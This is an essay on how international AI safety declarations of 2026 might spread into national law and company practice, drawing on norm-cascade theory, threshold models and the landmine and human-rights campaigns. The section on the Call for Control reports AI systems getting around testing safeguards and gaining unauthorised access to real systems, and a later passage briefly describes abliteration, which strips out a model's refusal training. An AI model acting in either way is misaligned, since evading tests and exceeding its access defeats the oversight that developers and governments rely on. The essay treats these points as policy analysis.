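# How international AI safety norms could spread into national law and company practice

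## What is a norm, and which AI safety norms exist to be spread?

International AI safety norms are shared expectations about how governments and companies should test, oversee and control the most capable AI. Since the late 2010s, governments, scientists and companies have written many of them into declarations, codes of conduct and summit statements, few of which are legally binding. Whether these norms matter depends on what each country and company does with them. A parliament may turn a declaration into a statute, a regulator may or may not check compliance, and a developer may adopt a practice that no law requires. Scholars of international relations and law have studied how international norms reach national law and company practice in other fields, including landmines, human rights, the ozone layer, money laundering and data protection, and most of the concepts for thinking about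 AI norms come from that work.

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave. Neighbours in a block of flats who expect each other to keep quiet after eleven at night share a norm, even if nobody has written it down. If they write it down and all sign it, they have a small-scale version of soft law, which means written commitments that no court enforces. A resident who breaks the rule faces only the neighbours' disapproval. If the town council then passes a noise bylaw with fines, the residents live under hard law, which means binding rules backed by courts or penalties. Diffusion is the process by which one actor's adoption of a norm or policy makes adoption by others more likely. For example, the block across the street might copy the rule after seeing how well the neighbours sleep.

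Governments can state explicitly whether an agreement is legally binding. On 12 November 2026, the British and Norwegian ministers for AI signed a statement on cooperation, including the exchange of good practice in testing advanced models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

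Most international texts on AI are not binding. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, list recommendations from the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and UNESCO, voluntary codes from the G7 and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, and a network of government safety institutes. Their few binding examples are EU legislation and a 2024 convention of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. They think having many forums is healthy, because no single body could keep pace with the technology and the others can continue if one fails. But a government with many texts to choose from can sign the one with the weakest requirements.

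### Four steps that the word "adopt" runs together

People who say that a country has adopted an AI safety norm can mean any of four things. If the norm is a duty to report serious incidents, they can mean that the prime minister has signed a declaration endorsing it. They can mean that parliament has passed a law setting out who must report, to whom and by when. They can also mean that an authority enforces the law by looking for unreported incidents and penalising the companies that hid them, or that company staff now report problems they would once have fixed quietly.

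Each event leaves different evidence. Anyone can read a list of signatures or a statute. The evidence of enforcement is inspections, orders and fines, which authorities often publish late. Changed behaviour is the hardest to establish, because it requires a guess about what the company would have done anyway, and the company may have promised only what it was already doing.

The steps need not come in order, and a country can skip some. Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. These documents set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California's legislature made them compulsory for the largest developers in 2025, although the US federal government has not joined the latest international declaration on the subject. Sierra Leone, by contrast, has signed that declaration, but even if it passed and enforced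 a model statute, the law would reach few of the engineers who train frontier models, the models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

### Six duties on offer

"AI safety" covers a great deal, but the norms that governments and campaigners now want others to accept come down to a handful of duties:

- Testing before release. The developer checks a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before customers can use it.
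- Independent evaluation. People outside the company run their own tests, with enough access to find what the company missed.
- Published safety frameworks. The developer commits itself in public to tests and to consequences if a model fails them.
- Incident reporting. The developer tells the authorities, and perhaps its competitors, when a model has caused serious harm or come close.
- Human control and shutdown. People can oversee a model and stop it, during training as well as after release.
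- Agreed red lines. Governments name capabilities or uses that no developer may pursue, whatever the benefit.

These norms are at very different stages. Companies have been practicing safety frameworks for some years. In a UK government announcement at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was already welcoming company pledges to halt models that present extreme risks until the developer can make them safe. Red lines are still only a request to governments. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reports that more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments in September 2025 to agree on some by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and neither of the two declarations that leaders signed in the autumn of 2026 contains a red line.

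### The Call for Control

The earlier of the two, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), appeared on 21 September 2026, two days before a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Jonas Gahr Støre, prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, president of Finland, head the list of names. The text opens by urging haste because AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and because leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outrun the means of managing it.

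The signatories then ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards, strengthen transparency through shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. They make a larger and vaguer request of UN member states, which is to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

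The word "mandatory" is odd here because the request to companies has no authority behind it. A company can drop a test that it imposes on itself. The last request also does not specify its thresholds, and nobody has yet agreed on them.

On the first day, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed. (The list has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) The group extended beyond the usual Western allies to include Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but the United States, China, Britain and France had not yet signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. By 2 November the count was about 30, according to the Slovak news agency report *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk,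 2026). All the first-day signatories were politicians, so the companies that would have to do the testing were not party to the call.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought companies in on 9 November 2026, when he gathered about fifty heads of government, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. A group of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the fullest version as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

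Its signatories make three commitments. First, they agree to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. It gives priority to loss of control over the models and to their misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As part of this commitment, they also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarks and results. Second, they promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, and policy makers accept that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Third, they commit to information sharing and early warning, which includes a promise by governments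 to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

How much a signatory has promised depends on the verb. Developers "commit" to disclose what their models can do, along with known limitations and risks, and to mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". They commit to support independent evaluation in line with existing practices, and only where that support is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. They merely "acknowledge" the risk of people removing a model's safeguards, for example by abliteration, which strips out a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. All sides "recognize the value" of stronger incident reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The shutdown promise is the most concrete of these, but it covers only operations within the developer's control. A company that publishes its model's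 weights cannot switch off the copies that other people run.

Set against the six duties, the two texts have different strengths:

| Duty | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies should make it mandatory | Common evaluation framework, with no explicit duty to test before release |
| Independent evaluation | Yes, with sufficient access | Developers support it where appropriate |
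| Published safety frameworks | Transparent safety protocols | Disclosure of capabilities, limits and known risks |
| Incident reporting | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Stronger reporting recognised as valuable, mechanism to be explored |
| Human control and shutdown | General principle of human control | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms |
| Agreed red lines | None, though a future body might act on thresholds | None |

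The governments asked for more on testing when they wrote alone, but they gained a promise about shutdown and corporate signatures by writing with the companies.

Government websites give different counts of those signatures. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society bodies and ten companies. The largest companies are Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the others are Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The Dutch list from the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, which makes nine governments and nine companies. The best available count is therefore nine governments and nine or ten companies, and the declaration remains open for signature.

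Even the wording of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) varies between versions. In the Dutch version and the one published by the Élysée, the French presidency, the signatories name verification among the matters that need immediate results. The Canadian version has the same sentence but omits verification. This may be a clerical error, but verification, meaning outside checks that parties keep their promises, is the item most likely to burden a signatory.

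The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The American absence especially weakens the declaration because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to comply with standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, and the government with the most authority over all three has promised nothing. Google and Meta both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so a general refusal to sign such commitments cannot explain their absence. The French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak, and it does lack any shared limit on acceptable risk.

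### Why similar laws do not prove diffusion

Some of the six duties are already binding law. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law requires incident reporting as well as the published framework. But a match between a declaration and a statute does not by itself show that the norm spread from one to the other.

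Matching rules are weak evidence that one place copied another. Suppose two blocks of flats have identical rules posted in the stairwell. One block may have copied the other, both may have written the same obvious rule after the same noisy street party, or the same management company may have put up its standard notice in both. Only the first case is diffusion between the blocks. Anthropologists have known of this difficulty since the 1880s and call it Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton. He objected to a study of customs across societies because some of the societies might have borrowed from each other and so could not count as independent cases.

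All of these explanations could apply to AI rules. Governments watch one another, but they also respond to the same events, and the break-ins by AI systems that the Call's signatories cite were reported everywhere at once. Industry supplies ready-made rules too, so if ten legislatures each require a safety framework, they may have taken the idea from the same few companies' published policies rather than from one another. That would still be diffusion, but from companies to states, and counting it as states persuading states would misidentify the route. Shared purposes can also make rules similar. Kerry and colleagues observe that nearly every national and international statement on AI aims both to gain the benefits and to manage the risks, and two governments that start with those aims may well arrive at incident reporting independently.

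Norway's part in the Call shows how closely the explanations can overlap. In early September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports Støre's response the following week, that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was by then in close contact with colleagues in other countries, and five days later the Call appeared. A shared shock, a warning from inside the industry and a round of calls between leaders all bear on the same decision within about two weeks, so comparing the resulting texts could not separate their effects.

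Differences between laws are also poor evidence that a norm has not spread. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*, compared eleven AI rulebooks and found that governments drew on ten policy areas and imposed different requirements to implement the same OECD principle. A norm can therefore spread widely and still be written differently in every law, so a search for matching clauses would miss its spread.

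Better evidence comes from details that coincidence would not produce. Copied wording is stronger evidence than a copied idea, and a copied mistake is stronger still. Records of who advised whom also help, as do cases where a country legislates soon after its neighbours despite having had no incident and hosting no developer. Another test is whether signatories of the Call for Control legislate sooner than similar countries that did not sign. Even if they do, signing may not be the reason, because governments that already intend to legislate are the most likely to sign. The Paris Call gives some support to this concern. Five of the six governments that signed it on its first day had also signed the Call for Control on its first day, so adding up the signatures on both texts would count much of the same enthusiasm twice.

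## When does a norm spread quickly among states?

About thirty governments had signed the Call for Control by early November 2026. That could be a promising start or close to the limit, because norms spread very unevenly. Some gain supporters for decades before most of the world adopts them within a few years, while others never spread beyond the governments that liked them from the outset.

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) explained this pattern in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, and much later research starts from their explanation. Using mainly the history of women's suffrage and the laws of war, they argued that a successful norm has a life cycle of emergence, cascade and internalization, with different people and motives driving each stage.

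### The life cycle of a norm

A new norm usually starts with someone who wants it badly. In 1859 Henry Dunant, a banker from Geneva, saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and pressed for a treaty requiring armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral, which became the first Geneva Convention. Commanders regarded captured medics and their supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that they could spare the wounded and still win.

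Finnemore and Sikkink call people like Dunant norm entrepreneurs, who work mainly by persuasion. Many gain nothing from their work and some suffer for it, as the suffragettes did on hunger strike, so their motives are hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea. They also need an organisation to work from. Some build one, as Dunant did. Others work through an existing body, whose staff may judge the norm according to their own training. Economists at the World Bank, for example, resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

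Once enough states have accepted a norm, a cascade begins, and other governments adopt it even if few people at home are asking them to. States that already accept the norm, international organisations and campaign networks praise governments that join and criticise those that do not, and sometimes they add sanctions or rewards. This is socialization, the adoption of a norm through belonging to a group. After governments signed the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross taught soldiers the new rules, collected reports of violations and publicised them. Governments respond to such pressure partly because their own citizens judge them by what foreigners say about them, partly because they want to belong, and partly because leaders like to think well of themselves.

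Once a norm is internalized, people stop arguing about it and rarely need to mention it, which makes it hard to notice. Few people today debate whether medics deserve protection in war. Professional training plays a large part in internalizing norms because doctors, soldiers, lawyers and economists learn what to value along with what to do, and they bring those values to the ministries that employ them. Repetition also helps.

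Many norms never win over enough states to spread quickly. The temperance campaign against alcohol failed to do so, although it was powerful and many of its organisers had also worked against slavery or for women's votes. Finnemore and Sikkink cite an explanation from research by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, that norms spread best when they concern legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially when a short chain of causes leads to the injury. They suggest that norms against smoking may have gained force when people learned what smoke did to bystanders.

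### A third of all states

Finnemore and Sikkink place a tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade. They tentatively hypothesize that a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have adopted it, and that some states count for more than others. They call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state, or if the state has unusual moral standing.

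Women's suffrage is the best evidence offered that a norm spreads faster once about a third of states have adopted it. By 1930, 82 years after the American women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, twenty states had given women the vote, about a third of those then in existence. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier pace. Before 1930 no country had adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without it. Some of the acceleration probably has other causes, such as the Second World War and the number of new states writing their first constitutions.

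Landmines are the other example. By May 1997 about sixty states, again close to a third of the total, supported banning them, and by December twice as many had signed a treaty to do so.

The evidence for a tipping point at one-third of states comes from only two cases, both successes. Every norm that becomes nearly universal must pass the one-third mark, so these cases prove little. A proper test would look for norms that stalled after reaching a third of all states, and Finnemore and Sikkink give no such cases. They also concede that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or shown how to predict when one would.

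### Why a cascade can stop at one

A sociology paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), offers a possible explanation. It considers situations in which people choose between two actions and the value of each depends on how many others choose it. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does.

His example was a riot among 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 throws a stone without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, the person with threshold 2 then sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

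If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the riot ends with one participant. The first person throws a stone, and everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but a reporter would probably describe the first crowd as full of radicals and the second as peaceful with one troublemaker.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general rule. For a cascade to reach all N members of a group, the following must hold at every level L from 0 to N − 1: the number of people whose threshold is L or lower must be greater than L. Otherwise the cascade stops at the first level where the rule fails. Here are the first few levels for the two crowds:

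| People already rioting (L) | Thresholds of L or lower, original crowd | Thresholds of L or lower, changed crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (cascade stops) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The changed crowd breaks the rule only at level 1, so if one more person had joined in for any reason, everyone in the square would have rioted.

Enthusiasm alone does not start a cascade. If everyone in a crowd has a threshold of 1, each person will join once one other person has, but nobody will go first. Luck also matters in less artificial crowds. Macy and Evtushenko repeatedly drew groups of 100 from one population, with thresholds clustered around 25. In about a quarter of the groups, nearly everybody ended up taking part, while in the rest participation died out. They then let people act out of character about 3 per cent of the time on average. The cascades now reached everyone, typically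 within 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody joined by accident and brought the total up to the next person's threshold. In groups of ten, there were too few accidents, and the results stayed almost as unpredictable as before.

For states, a threshold is the number of other governments that must adopt a norm before a given government will. Norway might need none, a cautious neighbour two or three, and a government reluctant to stand out a hundred. This may explain why the second and third signatories of a declaration can matter as much as the first, and why two norms with equally strong support can spread to very different numbers of states. It also suggests that a norm entrepreneur can help a norm spread by recruiting a missing early adopter or persuading a government to lower its threshold.

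The model has no universal tipping point, at a third or anywhere else. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person joins each round and the pace never increases. A sudden rush requires many actors with similar thresholds. If norms do tip at about a third of all states, many governments must be waiting until roughly that share has joined, and the share they wait for may differ by issue. Governments also tend to watch their neighbours and allies more than the whole world. A region of ten states is a small group, so whether a norm catches on there may depend largely on chance.

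The model leaves out several things when it is applied to states instead of crowds. It gives every actor the same weight, although a government may ignore forty small states and follow one large one. Sweijs and Romansky (2024) point out in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* that powerful states also have more chances to persuade others. They can also pay or threaten other states, and then the number of adopters hardly matters. The model keeps thresholds fixed, but persuasion changes them. It also assumes that joining becomes more attractive as others join. With weapons the opposite can happen, because a weapon becomes more valuable to the state that keeps it as its rivals give it up. A government could reason the same way about safety tests if it believed that they slowed its companies down.

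### The landmine campaign

The campaign against anti-personnel mines is the usual model for people who hope that small and medium-sized states can create a norm without the great powers. These mines are cheap, soldiers bury them by the thousand, and they keep killing and maiming people long after a war ends. In 1992 six organisations from the United States and Europe, including Human Rights Watch and the French group Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, with the American activist Jody Williams as coordinator. Within five years about a thousand organisations had joined, including medical charities and groups that cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs.

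Armies had treated landmines as an ordinary defensive weapon and a subject for military experts. Campaigners described them as a humanitarian disaster because they harm soldiers and children alike. They could appeal to a rule that governments already accepted, the ban on indiscriminate attacks in the laws of war. Finnemore and Sikkink, drawing on research by Richard Price, credit graphic images of injured people with much of the campaign's power. Viewers could understand how a mine had caused the injuries without an expert's explanation.

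Governments usually negotiated limits on landmines in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decided by consensus, so any state could block a ban, and in May 1996 the talks ended with tighter rules on the use of mines but no prohibition. That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting everyone back in December 1997 to sign a treaty. He had not cleared this with the other governments, and there was no agreed text. Axworthy acted like the people in Granovetter's model who don't wait for others to go first.

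Austria supplied a draft, and governments worked on it in a series of meetings that campaigners also attended. Since only supporters of a ban were supposed to take part, nobody could join simply to obstruct. At the final negotiation, in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The US delegation asked for changes, including an exception for American mines in Korea. The other delegations refused, and President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

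By then, states were already rushing to support the treaty. France and Britain, which both produced mines, had decided to support it in mid-1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink think their decisions may well have contributed to the cascade. They give South Africa as their example of a state with moral standing, because the support of Nelson Mandela's government influenced other African states in particular.

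Early that December 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, by the usual count. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 "ratified" it that month, but this confuses signing with ratifying. A state that signs announces an intention, but it is bound only after it ratifies, which in most countries requires a vote in parliament. Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, counts 121 signatures and three ratifications on the spot in her speech *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*. The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and the treaty allows no reservations.

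Finnemore and Sikkink suggest in a footnote that a treaty's entry into force may be a useful sign that a norm has reached critical mass. For landmines, the fortieth ratification came in September 1998, sixteen months after their own date for the tipping point and nine months after the signing in Ottawa. By that measure, the norm reached critical mass when the cascade was largely over. If the tipping point can move by more than a year depending on whether one counts supporters or ratifications, it is of little use for prediction.

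The Mine Ban Treaty's effect on states that stayed out matters more for AI. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined. *Norms Without the Great Powers* (Bower 2015) argues that such treaties can have force without the strongest states, which is a puzzle for the view that international rules depend on those states to create and enforce them. The American case is the best evidence for this argument. In 1998, Finnemore and Sikkink noted that the United States kept explaining why it still needed mines in Korea. They argued that it would have had nothing to explain if no norm existed.

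A later article, *Entrapping Gulliver* (Bower 2020), follows American landmine policy over 25 years. Campaigners and sympathetic politicians drew officials into a continuing argument about the harm that mines did to civilians, and held them to whatever they conceded. Successive administrations accepted more of the campaigners' description of the problem while still refusing the treaty. Because they had conceded that mines were a problem, officials began looking for alternatives. In 2014 the Obama administration limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula, which brought American policy close to the treaty everywhere else.

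I would give the treaty only part of the credit, because Congress had already halted exports of these mines in 1992, five years before any country signed it. The change was also unstable. President Trump dropped the Obama limits in 2020, President Biden restored them in 2022, and in 2024 Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Several European members have since left the treaty.

### Where the AI calls stand

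The United Nations has 193 members, so a third is 65 states. The thirty or so signatories of the Call for Control make up about 16 per cent of the membership, and the nine governments behind the Paris Call less than 5 per cent. A more generous count would add the 27 members of the EU, where the AI Act already makes some of these duties binding. That would bring the Call for Control's total to at most about 57, since several EU members have already signed it.

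If Finnemore and Sikkink are right, AI safety norms are still emerging. A government that turns them into law in 2027 will probably do so because people at home are pressing for it, and campaigners should not yet expect peer pressure from other states to replace their own efforts.

The signatures also mean less than the landmine ones, because the sixty governments of May 1997 supported a ban that can be stated in one sentence, while the signatories of the Call for Control support a list of good practices and a proposal to explore an institution. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear and specific norms tend to be more effective. Of the duties now proposed, a red line is closest in form to a landmine ban, but neither text contains one. The harm is also harder to show in pictures, because the incidents behind the Call were break-ins to computer systems and the feared catastrophe has not happened.

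The Paris Call has a bigger problem with critical states. By the test used for landmines, a state that neither makes nor uses the dangerous technology is not critical, and only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the leading AI models. Neither government has signed the Call. Stanciuc noted in September that Japan and India had not signed either, and that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. Japan and Britain have since signed, adding to the Call's numbers and prestige, but most of the testing that the signatories want would have to take place in companies under US or Chinese jurisdiction.

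A few signatories may also be critical because of the companies based there. The Netherlands, which signed both texts, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Neither text asks the Dutch government to use that position. The companies themselves may be the critical actors, but the life cycle mostly leaves them out because its adopters are states. Finnemore and Sikkink note an exception in a footnote, where environmental campaigners directly targeted McDonald's to get rid of its clamshell sandwich boxes. For AI, direct adoption by companies may be the main case, and the signatures of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on the Paris Call could matter more than those of most governments.

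Counting signatures therefore seems a poor way to measure progress. Forty more governments without a frontier developer could sign the Call and carry it past the one-third mark without changing any laboratory's tests. Some would sign for show, which Sweijs and Romansky describe as "norm signalling". A state declares its support to improve its reputation or gain a seat in discussions, then carries on as before. They argue that a norm needs to be verifiable and enforceable as well as acceptable to the main actors. Inspectors can find landmines in the ground or in a warehouse, but a company that skips a safety test may leave no evidence that an outsider could find.

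American landmine policy changed even though the United States never signed the Mine Ban Treaty. The signatories had turned a military question into a moral one, and officials in Washington had to answer it. Something similar could happen with AI. If sixty or seventy governments came to see releasing an untested model as morally unacceptable, American officials and executives would have to defend the practice at international summits.

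I find this reply only partly convincing. Mines were a minor weapon for the United States, which could look for substitutes, while both the United States and China regard AI as central to their rivalry. The shift on landmines also took decades, and the Call's signatories are asking for quick action because they think there is little time.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which are closer to frontier AI, have not gone well either. Governments hold them in Geneva under the same convention and consensus rule that the landmine campaigners gave up on. Sweijs and Romansky describe eleven guiding principles from 2019 and slow progress since, with China, Russia and the United States holding different views. Leaving that forum would be easy, but it worked for the landmine campaigners because a treaty without the great powers still removed millions of mines from its members' arsenals. A treaty on testing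 frontier models would cover very few of them without the United States and China.

When a government starts making excuses for not following a norm, as Finnemore and Sikkink found in American statements about Korea, that is an early sign that it recognises the norm. Otherwise it would have no need to make excuses. If American or Chinese officials, or Google and Meta, begin to explain in public why they cannot yet accept mandatory testing, campaigners will be able to hold them to what they said.

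## Can campaigns press reluctant governments and companies to adopt safety norms?

Holding people to what they have already said is an old campaigning tactic. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink call it accountability politics in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), their study of how people with little money and no army sometimes change what a government does. They focus on advocacy networks, in which campaigners, experts, officials and journalists in several countries share a cause and exchange information.

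### The boomerang

Campaigners who fail to persuade their own government can pass what they know to allies abroad. The allies then ask their own governments, or an international organisation, to press the campaigners' government. Keck and Sikkink call this the boomerang pattern. After the 1976 coup in Argentina, for example, judges turned away the relatives of people the army had abducted. The relatives took their evidence to Amnesty International, which sent a mission that November and published names of the missing. By 1978 the United States had stopped military aid to Argentina.

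The Argentine campaign needed to get credible facts to the right people quickly, a tactic Keck and Sikkink call information politics. It also had a strong symbol in the mothers who marched in front of the presidential palace with photographs of their children. The network used leverage politics when it recruited someone who could withhold the weapons and respect the generals wanted. Accountability politics, the fourth tactic, works best when a government has signed an agreement. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc, for instance, spent years quoting the human rights clauses of the 1975 Helsinki Accords to the governments that had accepted them.

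AI campaigners readily use symbols. The French group Pause IA planned a march in Paris for 14 November 2026, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty (Boero 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*). Information is harder for them to get. Argentine families knew who had disappeared, but the company that built a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it, so campaigners depend on its staff, its disclosures and outside evaluators.

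Campaigns for AI safety norms are weakest on leverage. An Anthropic researcher's public warning prompted Norway's prime minister to phone his colleagues in September 2026, and the leaders' Call for Control followed within days. That looks like the first half of a boomerang, but the second half, outside pressure, is missing because none of the signatories threatened to withhold anything from Washington or from a company. American campaigners are also less shut out at home than the Argentine families were, since they can lobby Congress, work through state legislatures or go to court.

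### Who gets hurt, and by whom

*Activists Beyond Borders* finds that campaigns do best on legal equality, or on bodily harm to vulnerable people when a short chain of causes links the harm to whoever is responsible. Keck and Sikkink show why the chain matters by comparing the World Bank with the International Monetary Fund. Activists could convince the public that the Bank was responsible for the damage done by a dam it had paid for. They had much more trouble blaming the Fund for food riots, because its loan conditions affect families only indirectly, through a finance ministry, a budget and the price of bread.

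Campaigns can also press companies directly. In 1977 American campaigners began a boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula in poor countries, where mothers often had to mix the powder with dirty water. In 1981 the World Health Organization's members adopted a marketing code by 118 votes to one, with only the United States opposed. Nestlé agreed to follow the code in 1984 and the campaigners suspended the boycott, though they resumed it in 1988, complaining that the company had broken its word. Nestlé had agreed to a norm that the most powerful government opposed. But the campaign was helped by visible harm to babies and by customers who could easily buy another brand of chocolate.

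### The spiral model, with Chile as the case

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink extended the boomerang model in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). In their spiral model, repeated pressure from abroad and at home moves a government through five phases. Chile is one of the book's cases.

The sequence starts with repression. After the coup of September 1973, General Pinochet's junta killed and tortured its opponents, while Chilean churches collected testimony and sent it abroad.

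In the next stage, denial, the government disputes the facts and also rejects outsiders' right to judge it. Pinochet cancelled a visit by a UN working group in July 1975. As late as January 1978 he held a vote asking Chileans to support him against "international aggression", and claimed about three-quarters of the ballots. Risse and his colleagues still count denial as progress, because a government that responds to an accusation acknowledges that it faces one.

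Then the government makes tactical concessions, minor gestures meant to reduce the pressure. In 1977 Pinochet dissolved his secret police, the DINA, and set up a successor. In July 1978 he let the UN group into Chile. Leaders tend to underestimate the effects of such gestures, which give opponents at home some room to organise and give everyone a promise to quote back to the government.

In the fourth phase, called prescriptive status, the government ratifies treaties, changes laws and stops arguing about whether the rule is valid. Chile ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1988, while Pinochet was still in office. He lost a plebiscite that October, and a civilian president took over in 1990. Rule-consistent behaviour, the last phase, came slowly. A truth commission reported in 1991, and in 1993 a court convicted the former head of the DINA.

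The whole sequence took about twenty years, and foreign pressure was only one of several causes. An economic collapse in 1982 led Chileans to protest in the streets, and Pinochet's own constitution had scheduled the vote that he lost.

### What makes a target vulnerable

*The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), by the same three editors, revises the model and concedes that the original included too little about the step from commitment to compliance, where many governments get stuck. The new version has four mechanisms that can influence a target: coercion, which includes enforcement by courts; incentives, such as sanctions and rewards; persuasion, which includes public shaming; and capacity-building, for governments that would comply if they had the trained staff or the money.

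Whether these campaigns work depends on five conditions. Democracies respond more readily than autocracies. A state that controls its territory can keep promises that a weak state cannot. A rule that a few officials can carry out is easier to keep than one that depends on thousands of police officers. Pressure also works better on a target that is materially vulnerable, meaning outsiders can deprive it of money, weapons or trade, or socially vulnerable, meaning it cares about its standing in a group that accepts the norm.

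On this account, the United States and China are both difficult for AI campaigners to influence. The United States is a democracy with a capable government, but it is hard to punish. Sikkink's chapter on American torture after 2001 treats the United States as a hard case for the same reason. China is also hard to punish, and it is not a democracy. One condition does favor testing frontier models, because only a handful of companies would have to do it.

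In a chapter of the 2013 volume, Nicole Deitelhoff and Klaus Dieter Wolf discuss how businesses that had violated human rights norms came to promote them. A company is often easier to hurt than a state because campaigns can reach its customers, investors and recruits.

### Denial and concession in AI

AI safety has no good counterpart to repression. Nobody accuses developers of trying to injure people, and outside the EU and a few US states, a company that skips a safety test breaks no law.

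Denial is easier to find, mostly in governments. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, and both the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The White House's AI Action Plan, quoted that September in Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, criticises "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct in international forums. Senator Ted Cruz wanted Congress to "counter excessive foreign regulation". Like Pinochet's ballot, these statements object to foreigners setting the rules and do not address whether the danger is real.

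A missing signature is weaker evidence of denial. France did not join the Call for Control at its launch, but Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (2026) warned against mistaking its absence for opposition to the principle. Seven weeks later, President Macron hosted the Paris Call.

American officials have softened a little since 2025. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the 2025 appeal for agreed limits, notes on its website that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails at their 2026 summit. It also counts Vance among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is a generous reading given that he told the Paris summit to put growth first. Campaigners have a reason to be generous, because they can later quote his words back to him.

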